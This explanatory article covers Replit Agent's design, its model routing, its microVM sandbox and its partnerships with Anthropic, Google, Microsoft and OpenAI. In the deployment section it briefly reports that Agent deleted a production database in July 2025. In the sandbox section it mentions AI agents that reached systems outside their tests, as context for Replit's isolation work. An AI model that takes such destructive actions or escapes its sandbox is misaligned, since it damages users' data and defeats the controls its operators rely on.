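# Replit's model and cloud partnerships with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

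## What Replit Agent is made of and who supplies each part

Replit is a California company whose website lets people build and run software in a web browser. Amjad Masad, a programmer who had worked at Codecademy and Facebook, founded it in 2016 with his wife, the designer Haya Odeh. Beginners used the site in its first years to run code without installing anything, according to Platformer's *Replit’s CEO on building a company that can run itself*. The company's main product today is Replit Agent, which it launched in September 2024. A user types a request in plain language, and Agent plans, writes, tests and publishes the software.

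Replit's customers changed along with its product. In *Replit CEO on AI breakthroughs* (Albergotti, 2025), Masad said, "We don't care about professional coders anymore." The article reported that the company had shrunk by half, to about 65 people, while Agent drove a fivefold increase in revenue in six months.

Replit's user figures are the company's own claims. Latent Space, a podcast on AI engineering, put the number of developers on the site at 22 million in May 2023. By April 2026 Replit had over 50 million registered users, according to 20VC's *Replit CEO on Why Coding Models Are Plateauing* (2026). That count includes anyone who has opened an account, so the number of people who use the site in a given month is presumably much smaller. Anthropic's *Replit democratizes software development with Claude on Google Cloud*, an undated customer story, gives more than 50 million users at the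 top and more than 40 million further down. The valuation is firmer, since investors put $400 million into Replit in March 2026 at a $9 billion valuation.

Replit Agent writes code using a language model, such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, that Replit rents from the company that trained it. Replit built what engineers call the harness around the model: the instructions, tools, permissions, tests and checks that let a text generator build an app. Both run on rented computers and databases, mainly Google's. Michele Catasta, Replit's president and head of AI, compares the model to a car engine and Replit's own work to the rest of the car. The comparison is imperfect because Replit can switch models partway through a task.

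### One request from start to finish

When the owner of a hair salon types "build a booking page with a customer list", the request goes first to Replit's harness, which adds standing instructions, a list of the available tools and some information about the project. Replit writes all of this and can change it at any time. In *The Perfect Substrate for AGI, with Replit CEO Amjad Masad*, a podcast interview by The Cognitive Revolution from the spring of 2025, Masad said that Replit put a lot of work into finding relevant material for the first version of Agent and placing it in the model's input. For the second version, Replit supplied less and let the model look for what it needed, because newer models had become good at searching a project by themselves.

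Replit's software then picks a model. The company calls this model routing and opened it to all users in August 2026. Replit's *Intelligent Model Routing* (2026) explains that subscribers on the Core and Pro plans can still choose a model by hand, and that administrators at large customers can restrict the choice to an approved list. The salon owner starts in Free Mode, which runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model. OpenAI's *Replit expands access to software creation with GPT‑5.6 Luna* (2026) adds that Replit can pass harder tasks to the larger GPT-5.6 Sol and then return to Luna. According to Anthropic's customer story, Replit uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 for long stretches of building and Claude Opus 4.7 for decisions about an app's overall structure. Replit reaches both Claude models through Google Cloud's Agent Platform, formerly called Vertex AI. A single step can therefore use a model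 that Anthropic trained, Google serves and Replit selected.

After Replit makes that choice, the model provider decides how the model behaves, what to charge for it and when to release a better one. Catasta told Fortune (2026) that Free Mode became possible because OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on July 30, less than three weeks before the launch.

The model returns the next action, not a finished app. For the booking page, an early action might be a command to create two database tables, one for customers and one for appointments, with each appointment linked to a customer. The harness runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated computer that Replit's software sets up for the project. The result, whether a new table or an error message, goes back to the model as input for the next action.

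Masad describes this loop as a small graph in which Agent collects context, edits files, runs the program, observes the result and goes back to collecting context. He thinks four to six stages are enough and that engineers who build a hundred have overdone it. If a machine crashes, the stages let Replit restart the job at the right point with the right information. Stages that need no judgement run as ordinary code, without the model. The model determines when the loop stops, which Masad sees as the difference between an agent and a chatbot that makes a few tool calls and returns. In 2025 Replit let the second version of Agent run for 5 to 15 minutes at a time. Anthropic now says sessions last more than six hours.

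Agent then tests the booking page by opening it in a browser, clicking through it, submitting forms and looking for the cause of anything that fails. Replit built the testing system, which relies on Claude's ability to interpret images. Anthropic says this method is three times as fast as general-purpose models that operate a computer and costs a tenth as much, but gives no details of the comparison. When Claude checks code that it wrote, a misreading of the original request can go unnoticed. For example, if the salon owner wanted one appointment per stylist and Claude interpreted the request as one per salon, the page may still pass every test.

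The last step is publishing the app, which goes onto Cloud Run, Google's service for running web applications. Its data goes into Cloud SQL, Google's database service. Google owns and maintains the machines, but Replit's software creates the database and holds the credentials for it. Replit's permissions therefore determine what Agent can do to the production database, which holds real customers' data once the app is in use. Agent deleted one such database in July 2025.

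A failure anywhere in this chain looks to users like a failure of Replit. Pingoru's *Anthropic Models Facing Issues* (2026) records that Replit's status page posted an incident under the same title on December 2, 2026, and listed Replit Agent as the only affected component. Replit wrote that it had found the cause and was pushing a fix, which suggests that at least part of the problem was something Replit could repair.

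Even people who admire Replit Agent disagree about how much of the result comes from the model. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, had found other companies' agents strikingly simple, with one prompt, access to a command line, and a strong model. He suggested that the model delivered most of the value. Masad thought this overstated. He argued that a model does worse on a machine where it cannot install the packages it needs, or where it does not receive the errors that appear in the browser. He also argued that better models make this environment matter more, because they can make better use of it. The argument is plausible, but Masad gave no measurements for it. Comparing one model's results on the same tasks in Replit's harness and in a bare one would settle the question.

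Replit has kept adding to the harness. In November 2026, it introduced Missions, which coordinates many agents towards one goal within limits the customer sets (Replit, 2026). In the company's own trial, a group of agents built a monitoring tool called DataCat in two days on a budget of $3,000.

### The sandbox

The sandbox is the part of Agent that Replit can most fairly call its own, and it is much older than Agent. It began as a way to run beginners' code safely. *Inside Replit’s New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (Abdulhussein et al., 2026), by three Replit engineers, describes the original version as Docker containers spread over Google Compute Engine virtual machines.

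Containers keep programs apart, but the programs still share the core of the host's operating system, the kernel. A flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its container and get into another. That risk was tolerable for pupils practising Python, but it is less so for agents that run commands unsupervised for hours. Abdulhussein points to recent incidents in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached systems outside their tests.

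In November 2025 Replit started again from scratch, with a new engine that runs each sandbox in a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine that has a Linux kernel to itself and only the few virtual devices it needs. The processor's virtualization features, which Linux exposes through a component called KVM, now separate each customer's sandbox from the others and from the host machine. Replit still uses containers, but only inside each sandbox. To keep start-up fast, it keeps a pool of microVMs running and attaches a customer's disk to one on demand. Replit was using the engine internally by February 2026 and moved hundreds of millions of projects onto it over the following months, which it says caused no data loss.

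The design is Replit's, but the program that runs the microVMs, Cloud Hypervisor, is open-source software that Replit patched. The design has made Replit less dependent on Google, because the engine also runs in a customer's own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whichever the customer chooses.

A sandbox isolates projects from one another, but it does not stop an agent from damaging the project it is working on, because the agent's work there involves opening files and changing data. Permissions and backups have to protect against that damage.

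### Why Replit rents its main model

Replit once meant to depend less on outside suppliers. Shortly before releasing its first model in 2023, it published a post giving three reasons for training its own models. It wanted models that knew the web languages popular on its site, less reliance on a handful of AI companies, and costs low enough that a student coding on a phone in India could have the same AI as a professional in Silicon Valley.

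Replit's engineers started with The Stack, a public collection of 2.7 terabytes of openly licensed code in more than 350 programming languages. They removed personal information and machine-generated code, built a custom vocabulary and trained the model on rented processors. On May 2, 2023, Replit released replit-code-v1-3b, free for others to use and modify. Willison (2023), in *replit-code-v1-3b*, noted the next day that the model had 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was designed for code completion. Slides by Catasta (2023) show that Replit trained a second version further on code from users' public projects, which competitors lacked. This code came to 37 billion tokens (fragments of text), and the model went through it three times.

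Replit relied on suppliers even for this work. MosaicML, now part of Databricks, provided the training platform, and Catasta told Databricks that building such infrastructure from end to end would have been extremely hard. Replit also kept using other companies' models. In 2023 Masad presented Model Farm, a tool for calling language models from inside a user's own app, which launched with models from Google Cloud (AI Engineer, 2023).

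Code completion is also a much narrower job than Agent's. A completion model suggests the next few lines while a programmer types, and Replit kept its models small because the suggestions have to appear almost instantly. An agent has to plan, act, check the results and correct itself over a long series of steps. Masad had doubted that this would be possible before 2030. Albergotti reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed this, and cites its record score in October 2024 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults. Agent had launched the month before, so that score may have confirmed Replit's choice of model but could not have prompted it. Catasta dates the decision to the original release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

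Replit then dropped the idea of a proprietary model. It had expected its records of how people write, run and publish software to give it an advantage, but Anthropic's model worked well enough without them. Masad told Albergotti that "just the fact that we're able to get here without using our data" raised a lot of questions for the industry. Replit also had to consider what would protect its business, since Anthropic sells the same model to Replit's competitors. Masad's answer was convenience. People could pay for Claude directly, but they would then have to rent a server and install the programming tools on it, and most would give up first. The research team that had trained Replit's models turned largely to evaluations, which are tests of how well each new outside model performs in Agent.

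In April 2026, 20VC asked Masad why Replit had not built its own model, as the rival coding tool Cursor had. According to Podcast Digest's *Replit CEO* (2026), an unofficial summary of the episode, Masad answered that Anthropic was spending so heavily on agents that competing would have been foolish. He reportedly added that in-house models were becoming worth considering again, because progress in coding models was levelling off and good open models were now available to build on. The levelling-off is doubtful, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both released much stronger models since April. The rest of his reasoning is more convincing for small, specialised models. Masad told Platformer in August 2026 about training one such model for Replit, which estimates what a request will cost before the user commits to it.

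So Replit gave up the independence it wanted in 2023 and kept the other two aims by different means. It tailors the product through the harness, and it holds down costs by sending easy work to cheap models. The agreements that replaced its own model, and those that host and sell the product, fall into this order:

| Date | Supplier | What the supplier provides |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Google Cloud | Language models for Replit's Model Farm |
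| 2024 | Anthropic | Claude, as the main model behind Replit Agent |
| July 2025 | Microsoft | Sale of Replit to businesses through the Azure marketplace |
| December 2025 | Google Cloud | A multi-year extension of the partnership |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna for Free Mode, with GPT-5.6 Sol for harder tasks |

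## Anthropic's Claude as the main model, and the move to several suppliers

Claude was Replit Agent's main model from the start, and for almost two years new versions of Agent followed new versions of Claude. The first version ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the end of February, Replit (2025) opened the second version, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to early testers, and in May it moved Agent to Claude Sonnet 4. Agent 4, the 2026 version, divides its work between Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Opus 4.7, which Replit (2026) began using for Agent's Power mode on April 17.

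Users picked a mode (Lite, Economy or Power by April 2026), and Replit chose the model that ran in it. The practical reason is that a harness has to be tuned to its model. One model may need a reminder to run the program after each edit, while another does so unprompted and wastes steps if reminded. Models also differ in how reliably they produce file changes in a given format. In *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1*, a November 2026 study, the software vendor Runta ran 22 harnesses with five models on the same 62 tasks, four times each. The best-value harness was different for each model, which suggests that this tuning carries over poorly. A company that adds a second model therefore has to write and test a second set of instructions, then keep both up to date.

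Replit had to repeat this work for each Claude release, and Anthropic helped by giving it early access to new models. Catasta told Anthropic that an early preview felt like "receiving a shiny toy at Christmas", after which Replit had to work hard to get the next version of Agent ready. Replit often launched that version on the day Anthropic released the model, so customers got the upgrade at once and Replit shared in the publicity, which Catasta called "an incredible marketing pop". Early access also gave Anthropic some power over Replit, because Anthropic decides which customers see a model before its release.

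### How much the model contributes

Catasta compares the model to an engine and Replit's work to the rest of the car, but he gives the model most of the credit for opening programming to beginners: "the power of the model is what makes the difference." He said this for an Anthropic customer story, where such praise is to be expected. Masad puts more weight on the environment that Replit builds around the model.

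The closest thing to a test of the question comes from Ramp, a company that sells expense-management software, and does not involve Replit. Ramp gave various models the same coding benchmark twice, once in each model's own harness and once in a generic one that offered only a command line. micjm's *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (2026), a blog post, picks out the models that lost the most and the least from the change. The figures are shares of tasks solved:

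| Model | Own harness | Generic harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Swapping the model mattered much more than swapping the harness. In the generic harness, Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Luna by 30 points, while no model lost as much as 10 points when moved out of its own harness. The strongest models also lost the least, which is where micjm's title comes from. But GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder less than one, although they score almost the same on the general ability index micjm uses. Some models may have had more training inside their own harness.

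This is evidence against Masad's claim that better models make the surroundings matter more. It isn't decisive, because a command line on a working machine already gives a model much of what he has in mind, such as the ability to install packages. Solving benchmark tasks also differs from building an app with a database and putting it online.

The weaker models matter more for Replit's business because it has been moving routine work to cheap models. GPT-6 Luna's gap to Fable 5.2 shrinks from 30 points to 21 when each model runs in its own harness. If Replit's harness has a similar effect, it improves cheap models the most.

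A harness can also have a large effect on cost. Runta found that, with the same model, the most expensive harness cost between 1.8 and 5 times as much per task as the cheapest. An engineer at Anthropic reported in March 2026 that better prompts and harness design had raised Claude's performance at building apps well above its baseline, but that the gains then stopped. The engineer responded with another harness, which used several agents, so the earlier design may have been the limit rather than Claude.

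Replit's best-known claim for its own harness, that its browser testing is three times faster and ten times cheaper than general-purpose models, is also about efficiency. Replit's *Introducing Agent 3* already makes the claim, and Anthropic repeats it for Agent 4, although the models in the comparison have changed since. Neither company gives the share of bugs that each method catches, so the figures don't show whether the faster, cheaper test finds as many. The testing also relies on Claude's vision, so the figures can't measure the harness alone.

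### Losing a model

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a more powerful model than any it had offered the public before. Three days later, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend it and a related model, Mythos 5, for all users, according to the newsletter This week in Claude's *Fable 5 launched, then the US government suspended it* (2026).

Fable 5 came back on July 1 with some restrictions, after customers had gone 19 days without it. GitLab (2026), a code-hosting company that had added Fable 5 to its own agent on launch day, told customers that some routine coding tasks might still go to Claude Opus 4.8, even when they selected Fable 5, while Anthropic refined its safety filters.

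The order affected Replit's users less than it might have because it did not cover the Sonnet and Opus models that Agent 4 ran on. Anyone who had started building with Fable 5 could go back to an older Claude model. If the order had also covered Opus 4.7, Power mode would have suddenly lost its model, and Replit would have had to tune Agent quickly for a replacement.

Suppliers also retire models routinely. On June 15 Anthropic stopped serving Claude Sonnet 4 through its API, the interface other companies' software uses to call a model. Agent had already moved to newer models, so this did Replit no obvious harm. But Replit, which adopted Sonnet 4 in May 2025, could have kept using it for about 13 months at most, however well it worked.

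### What Claude costs

Cost gave Replit a more constant reason to use other suppliers. Replit has not published what it pays Anthropic, but list prices allow a rough estimate. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for its top public model, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. An agent sends the model its instructions, the relevant files and a record of earlier steps every time it asks for the next action, so the input adds up quickly.

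A long building session that used 5 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would cost $48 at list price. A harness can reduce this by keeping the first part of every request identical, because Anthropic can then reuse its earlier processing of that text and charges only $0.20 per million tokens for it. If 90% of the input were reused, the session would cost about $13, before any charge for storing the text. That is most of the $20 monthly price of Replit's Core subscription, which helps explain why Replit meters its stronger modes with credits.

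Anthropic also competes with Replit by selling its own programming agent, Claude Code. It released eight versions of Claude Code in the week of the Fable suspension, according to This week in Claude. Anthropic can run Claude Code on its own models at cost, while Replit has to pay Anthropic's price and then make a profit on top. Moving to OpenAI does not solve this problem, since OpenAI also has a coding agent, Codex. Having several suppliers helps more, because Replit can move work away from one that raises its prices.

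### Free Mode and routing

On July 31, Replit (2026) began letting users choose Agent's main model. An early list in Replit's *Model selector* had 17 entries from six companies, including the Chinese developers of Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM. Counting faster variants separately, Claude accounted for five of the seven models in Power mode, at the expensive end of the list, and none of the four in Lite, at the cheap end. Replit's *Explore with different models* recommended Claude Fable 5 for the company's design tool. That guide compares changing the model to changing the designer, which suggests that the model matters a good deal to the result.

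Users could also send the same request to up to four models and compare the results, at about four times the price. This is the closest customers can get to testing the models in Replit's harness, though a single comparison is weak evidence.

Less than three weeks later, Replit made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna the starting point for most paying users. *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Free Mode became the default on the Core plan and on Pro, which costs $100 a month. Free Mode lets people chat, plan and build without spending the credits that pay for stronger models. Users still need a subscription, and Replit (2026) sets usage limits that depend on the plan.

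When the selector opened, Luna was one of four cheap models in Lite, alongside Kimi, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini Flash. Masad said in OpenAI's announcement that the company's recent price cuts had allowed Replit to offer Free Mode to millions of users. An OpenAI executive told Forlini that OpenAI could cut Luna's price because it was running the model more efficiently. If so, the low price is more likely to last than a promotional discount. Even so, Replit's default mode now depends on one supplier's pricing, a similar position to when it relied on a single supplier's releases for its best mode.

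Replit's relationship with OpenAI is also older than its relationship with Anthropic. Replit was an early user of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Catasta told Forlini that the two companies were working "more and more closely" and that Free Mode was the first of many joint launches.

Model routing followed on August 26 and made the choice of supplier less visible. By then the modes were Free, Power and Max. Free Mode always routes automatically. Users can choose a model themselves only in Power and Max, where subscribers can also set how much reasoning a model uses for each response. Replit notifies users when work moves from Free Mode to a mode that can cost money, and they can refuse the switch. Routing is also the initial setting for large customers.

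Replit therefore no longer has a single default model. For Core and Pro subscribers, the default is Free Mode, which launched on Luna. In its release notes, Replit describes the mode only as selecting a model automatically, so it could replace Luna without changing the interface.

Replit says routing gave the same output quality in its tests at 65% lower cost than the previous version of Max Mode. Because Replit wrote the router, the result could indicate how much the harness adds, but it is hard to interpret because Replit has not published the tasks, the number of runs or how it judged quality. It also doesn't specify whether the cost is its own or the customer's.

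The baseline is also doubtful. Replit retired Max Mode in April and brought it back in August, so the "previous version" may have run on models that were months old. Max was Replit's most powerful setting, and a router can save a lot compared with it just by using cheaper models for easy work. OpenAI's price cut came four weeks before the announcement. If the tests used the new Luna price, some of the 65% saving came from that cut.

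Routing also creates a conflict of interest. In Free Mode, the subscription price is fixed and Replit pays for the model, so Replit saves money whenever a request stays on a cheap model. A user who gets a mediocre result cannot easily tell whether a stronger model would have done better.

### The October dispute

On October 16, 2026, Masad said that Replit no longer worked with Anthropic. *Streit um Partnerschaft* (2026), a German news report, says his reason was that he thought OpenAI's models produced consistently better results at vibe coding, which means building software by describing it in plain language. But insiders said that the partnership still existed.

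Replit's product fits the insiders' account better. On the day of Masad's statement, Replit added a new Claude model to its selector. Releasebot's *Replit Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's weekly notes, records these additions to Agent that autumn:

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| September 25 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna Fast |
| October 2 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
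| October 16 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | None |
| October 30 | None | GPT-6.1 Terra |

Reports a few days after the statement were milder, describing OpenAI as Replit's preferred partner and Claude as still available to select. "Preferred" could refer to the default model, a discount or joint marketing, and users would notice only the first of these. Replit was certainly still using Claude on December 2, because it posted a notice that day about faults in Anthropic's models. Pingoru classed the incident as minor.

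Masad's judgement of quality is harder to check. Catasta had said in Anthropic's customer story, when Agent ran on Opus 4.7, that since 2024 "Anthropic has had the best coding models on the market". Each man was promoting the supplier he was discussing. Both could still have been right when they spoke, because newer OpenAI models had come out by October.

Ramp's results suggest another explanation, that the ranking depends on the harness. With each model in its own harness, GPT-6.1 Terra solved 70.4% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 67.8%. In the generic harness, Opus 5.5 solved 71.2% and GPT-6.1 Terra solved 60.6%. OpenAI's models could therefore be better inside Replit and worse somewhere else. Replit already tests models on real tasks to decide where to route work, so it presumably has the data to support or refute Masad's claim.

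The two accounts of the partnership may be compatible, since Replit could have given up early previews and joint launches with Anthropic but kept buying Claude through Google Cloud like any other customer.

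## Google and Microsoft: hosting, access to models and sales

Google rents computers to Replit, resells Claude to it, supplies it with Gemini models and sells Replit's product to business customers. Replit would probably find Google harder to replace than any model provider. Replit's software can switch models in the middle of a task, but changing hosts would mean moving customers' projects, apps and databases.

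Replit moved to Google Cloud after an outage at its previous cloud provider, and stayed because it was so easy to get started, according to Google Cloud's *Replit*, an undated case study. Google also gave it credits through a programme for start-ups, which helped it expand quickly. By the study's count, Replit's users had put more than 100,000 apps on Cloud Run.

According to the *Overview* page of Replit's documentation, when an owner publishes an app, Replit takes a snapshot of its files and runs it separately from the version in the editor. Later edits reach the public only when the owner publishes again. Each customer gets a separate Google Cloud project, so customers don't share computing power, storage or stored passwords. The apps run in the United States, though enterprise customers can ask for the European Union instead.

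Because Replit relies on Google Cloud for so much, a fault there can stop the editor, the published apps and access to Claude at once. On June 12, 2025, a Google Cloud outage disrupted Replit along with Spotify, Discord and Snapchat, according to a headline on AlternativeTo, a software directory. Google took several hours to restore all its services. It is unclear from the headline how long Replit was disrupted or whether published apps failed as well as the editor. A second model provider is little help in such an outage, because no model can build anything while the sandbox is down.

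Google's own models have played a smaller part. In March 2023, Google Cloud (2023) announced that its models would be available in Ghostwriter, Replit's coding assistant at the time, and that Google's developers would get access to Replit's editor. After Agent launched, Replit used Claude to build software and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast and cheap model, to run a companion tool called Assistant, which fixed errors and added features.

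In September 2025, Google began offering Replit in its cloud marketplace, where businesses buy other companies' software through their Google account. Replit told enterprise customers that they could pay with Google Cloud credits they already had. Large companies often commit to spending a set amount with a cloud provider, so a purchase that uses existing credits is much easier to approve than a new contract.

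Google may also own a small part of Replit. Unconfirmed reports list its AI Futures Fund, which backs AI start-ups, among the investors in Replit's $250 million round of September 2025. The agreement the two companies signed that December included no investment. Particle.news' *Google Cloud Strikes Multi-Year Replit Deal to Push Enterprise Vibe-Coding* reports that Masad said Replit wasn't raising capital.

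### Buying Claude through Google

If the salon's booking page shows an error and Replit asks Claude to fix it, the error message and the relevant files go to Vertex AI, where Google runs Claude on its own hardware. Google then bills Replit for the tokens and pays Anthropic its share, while the salon owner pays only Replit.

Google normally sells other companies' models in this way, and Anthropic does not ordinarily receive the text of the request. The salon's data therefore stays with Google, which already stores it. Replit has not published its contract, so the terms may differ, for example on how long Google keeps the text. If Replit picks an OpenAI model for the same repair, the files may go to another company, which could be one reason large customers restrict which models they approve.

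Masad says Replit uses Vertex AI because it connects easily with Google's other services, such as Cloud Run. Google Cloud says Vertex AI also keeps Replit's costs and subscription fees "reasonable and predictable", but gives no prices. Replit is still exposed to Anthropic's decisions about its models when it buys access through Google. For instance, the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 applied to all users.

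Google benefits from Claude's success in other ways. It has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which is also a large Google customer. The Decoder's *Google Cloud enters multi-year partnership with Replit* notes that Anthropic announced plans in October 2025 to rent up to one million of Google's AI chips. So when Replit uses Claude instead of Gemini for a request, Google loses business for its own model but still makes money from the request.

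### The December 2025 agreement

On December 4, 2025, Google Cloud and Replit announced a multi-year extension of their partnership. Jindal reported in *Replit Brings Vibe Coding to Google Cloud for Enterprises* that Google would remain Replit's primary cloud provider and that Replit would use more of Google's services. Replit also added support for Gemini 3, two cheaper Gemini models and the image generator Imagen 4. It had recently put Gemini 3 into its Design mode.

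The companies also agreed to sell Replit together through Google's marketplace and its co-selling programmes, in which Google's sales staff help sell a partner's product to Google's customers. In *Google taps Replit to rival Anthropic and Cursor in vibe coding war*, Çelebi (2025) quotes Masad as saying both companies wanted to "make enterprise vibe coding a thing". Replit had plenty of individual users by then but less experience selling to large companies, many of which already had contracts with Google.

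Neither company disclosed the agreement's price, its length, any minimum spending or the split of revenue from joint sales. The minimum spending matters most for judging how dependent Replit is on Google. If Replit promised Google a large sum, it has to keep most of its work there until the agreement ends, even if its software could run elsewhere. Without such a promise, "primary" may only mean that most of the work was already there.

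Each customer that Google won for Replit probably brought Anthropic some business, because Claude was Replit Agent's main model. Much of the press coverage nevertheless presented the agreement as a move against Anthropic. eWeek wrote in *Google and Replit Partner to Bring ‘Vibe Coding’ to Corporate America* (2025) that it gave Replit the resources to challenge rivals such as Anthropic and Cursor. Anthropic did compete with Google and Replit through Claude Code, which had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue that November.

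Gemini does not seem to have become much more prominent in Agent since then. Releasebot's *Replit Updates & Release Notes* (2026) shows that none of the models Replit added to its selector in autumn 2026 came from Google. Google's models may still do work that users don't see, such as generating images or handling easy requests in automatic modes.

Google also competes with Replit. Around the time of the agreement, it launched Antigravity, a programming tool in which agents built on Gemini 3 write code. It also makes Gemini CLI, an agent that works from the command line. In February 2026, Replit released an extension that lets people create and work on Replit projects from inside Gemini CLI (Replit, 2026). More than 300 other extensions were already in the same directory.

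In June 2026 Google Cloud (2026) announced a similar partnership with Lovable, one of Replit's closest rivals. Lovable agreed to build on Google's infrastructure and Gemini models, and Google listed Lovable's agent in a gallery for its business customers. Google earns money from hosting whichever company attracts more customers, so it has little reason to favour Replit.

### Microsoft as a sales channel

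Replit (2025) announced its partnership with Microsoft on July 8, 2025, five months before the new Google agreement. Microsoft would sell Replit through the Azure Marketplace, its own shop for business software. Replit would also connect its product to three services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and each has a close counterpart among the Google services that Replit was using:

| Job | On Azure | On Google Cloud |
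|---|---|---|
| Running published apps | Azure Container Apps | Cloud Run |
| Renting virtual machines | Azure Virtual Machines | Compute Engine |
| Storing an app's data | Neon Serverless Postgres | Cloud SQL |

Neon is a separate company's version of the open-source database Postgres. Azure customers can buy Neon through their Microsoft account. Okemwa wrongly describes Neon as Microsoft's own in *AI "vibe coding" platform Replit partners up with Microsoft for Azure*.

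In principle, Replit could therefore run a customer's app without Google. It would manage the Azure machines itself, much as it manages Google's. According to the announcement, deployment to a customer's own Azure account would come later.

Neowin's *Vibecoding platform Replit now available on Microsoft Azure* reported that users could already publish to Azure, but Replit's announcement said only that they would "soon" be able to. Replit's current documentation still says that Google Cloud supports its infrastructure and that every customer, including enterprises, gets a Google project for published apps. Replit therefore seems to have rarely hosted apps on Azure, if it ever made that option generally available, and a company that buys Replit through Microsoft may well have its apps running on Google Cloud.

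According to *Microsoft teams up with startup Replit* (Albergotti, 2025), Microsoft also promised that Replit apps bought through its marketplace would come with guardrails against the problems of amateur coding, such as security holes. Albergotti does not say what the guardrails were, so they could have been new checks by Microsoft or controls that Replit already had. Replit's announcement mentions governance tools and an outside audit of its security controls (SOC 2 Type II). That kind of audit covers how Replit runs its own service, so it provides little evidence about whether an app that Agent wrote for a customer is secure.

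Replit's deal with Microsoft was not exclusive, and Replit stayed with Google, as Okemwa reported at the time. Some reports misread the deal as a change of host, including Radom's *Replit Shifts Cloud Partnership from Google to Microsoft* (2025), which said that Replit had decided to switch its cloud services from Google to Azure. Okemwa reasonably expected Google to lose some of the apps that people built with Replit, but the December agreement and Replit's documentation suggest that any loss was small.

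Albergotti called the deal a "Trojan Horse" for Anthropic's models and a sign that Microsoft and OpenAI, in which Microsoft holds a large stake, were growing apart. Customers who bought Replit from Microsoft in July 2025 did mostly get Claude. The description has fit less well since August 2026, when Replit made an OpenAI model the starting point for many users.

### Fabric apps and work on Windows

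The Microsoft partnership started as a way to sell Replit, but in 2026 it began to add features to the product. On June 5 Replit (2026) introduced apps for Microsoft Fabric, a platform on which companies store and analyse business data. For example, a sales manager can ask Agent for a dashboard of monthly growth and share a link to a Power BI semantic model, a company's agreed description of its data and how to calculate its figures. Agent reads that description, writes queries in Microsoft's DAX language and builds the charts. It can then publish the dashboard to Microsoft's servers using Rayfin, Microsoft's open-source toolkit.

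These apps depend much less on Replit for safety than ordinary ones. Each viewer signs in with a Microsoft account, and the app reads data under that person's identity, according to Replit's documentation. If a regional manager isn't allowed to see head-office salaries in Fabric, the dashboard can't show them to that manager, even if Agent made mistakes in the code. The first version could only read the connected data, so a faulty dashboard might show the wrong total but could not delete the sales records behind it.

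Replit relaxed the second of these limits on November 13, when it let Fabric apps create, change and delete database records. An app can now approve expenses as well as display them, for example, but a bug can also do lasting damage to the data. On November 18, Replit's *Build where your business works* (2026) announced that the Fabric integration was generally available.

Microsoft competes with Replit even in building Fabric data apps. Its own guide to building them recommends opening its code editor, VS Code, and giving the job to Copilot, its AI assistant. At the time of the 2025 deal, The Decoder's *Replit and Microsoft enter into partnership* reported that Replit didn't see itself as a direct competitor of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers, because it was aiming at business users who wanted prototypes. That distinction is weaker for Fabric, where a business analyst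 could use either company's agent to build the same dashboard from the same template.

On October 9, 2026, Replit also opened a private preview of a Windows desktop app that builds and runs software on the user's own PC. Each build gets a sandbox based on technology from Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA, which isolates it as Replit's own engine does in the cloud. Local work on Windows became generally available on November 18, along with a connection to Microsoft Teams. Local work reduces the need for Google's computers while an app is being built, but the user still needs a model, which normally runs in the cloud, and somewhere to publish the result.

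### Running Replit in a customer's own cloud

On October 16, 2026, Replit (2026) introduced Bring Your Own Cloud, which lets enterprise customers run some or all of Replit in their own account with Microsoft, Google or Amazon. It has three versions:

| Option | What runs in the customer's account | Availability in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full BYOC | The whole platform, including Agent's harness, and all published apps | Private preview |
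| BYOC for Published Apps | Published apps | Early access |
| Image Exports | Apps that the customer exports and then hosts itself | Early access |

With the full version, Replit installs what it calls a cell, a self-contained copy of its platform with computing power, storage, integrations and the harness. The customer's security team can decide which internal systems Agent may reach and which outside connections it may make. This version takes the most work to set up. With BYOC for Published Apps, employees still build on Replit's machines and press the same Publish button, but the finished app goes to the customer's account and can use private databases there.

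Replit says the full version lets people work with core company data "without any of it ever leaving your premises". Whether that is true depends on where the language model runs, because the harness has to send it parts of files, error messages and sometimes data. Replit's list of what the platform includes does not mention a model. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all sell access to Claude, so a customer could perhaps keep requests to the model within the same cloud. A customer with strict rules would need to check this for each model on its approved list, because automatic routing could otherwise send a request elsewhere.

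Bring Your Own Cloud depends on Replit's new sandbox engine. Abdulhussein says Replit adapted the engine so that saved microVMs would move more easily between different kinds of server. Replit manages tens of thousands of microVMs with Kubernetes, open-source software that all the big cloud providers support.

So far the option has reduced Replit's reliance on Google only slightly. It is for enterprise customers, so nothing changes for Core and Pro subscribers. The full version is still in private preview, and in the other two versions Agent still builds on Replit's usual infrastructure. Some customers will also choose Google as their own cloud, in which case Google will still get the hosting revenue, but from the customer instead of Replit.

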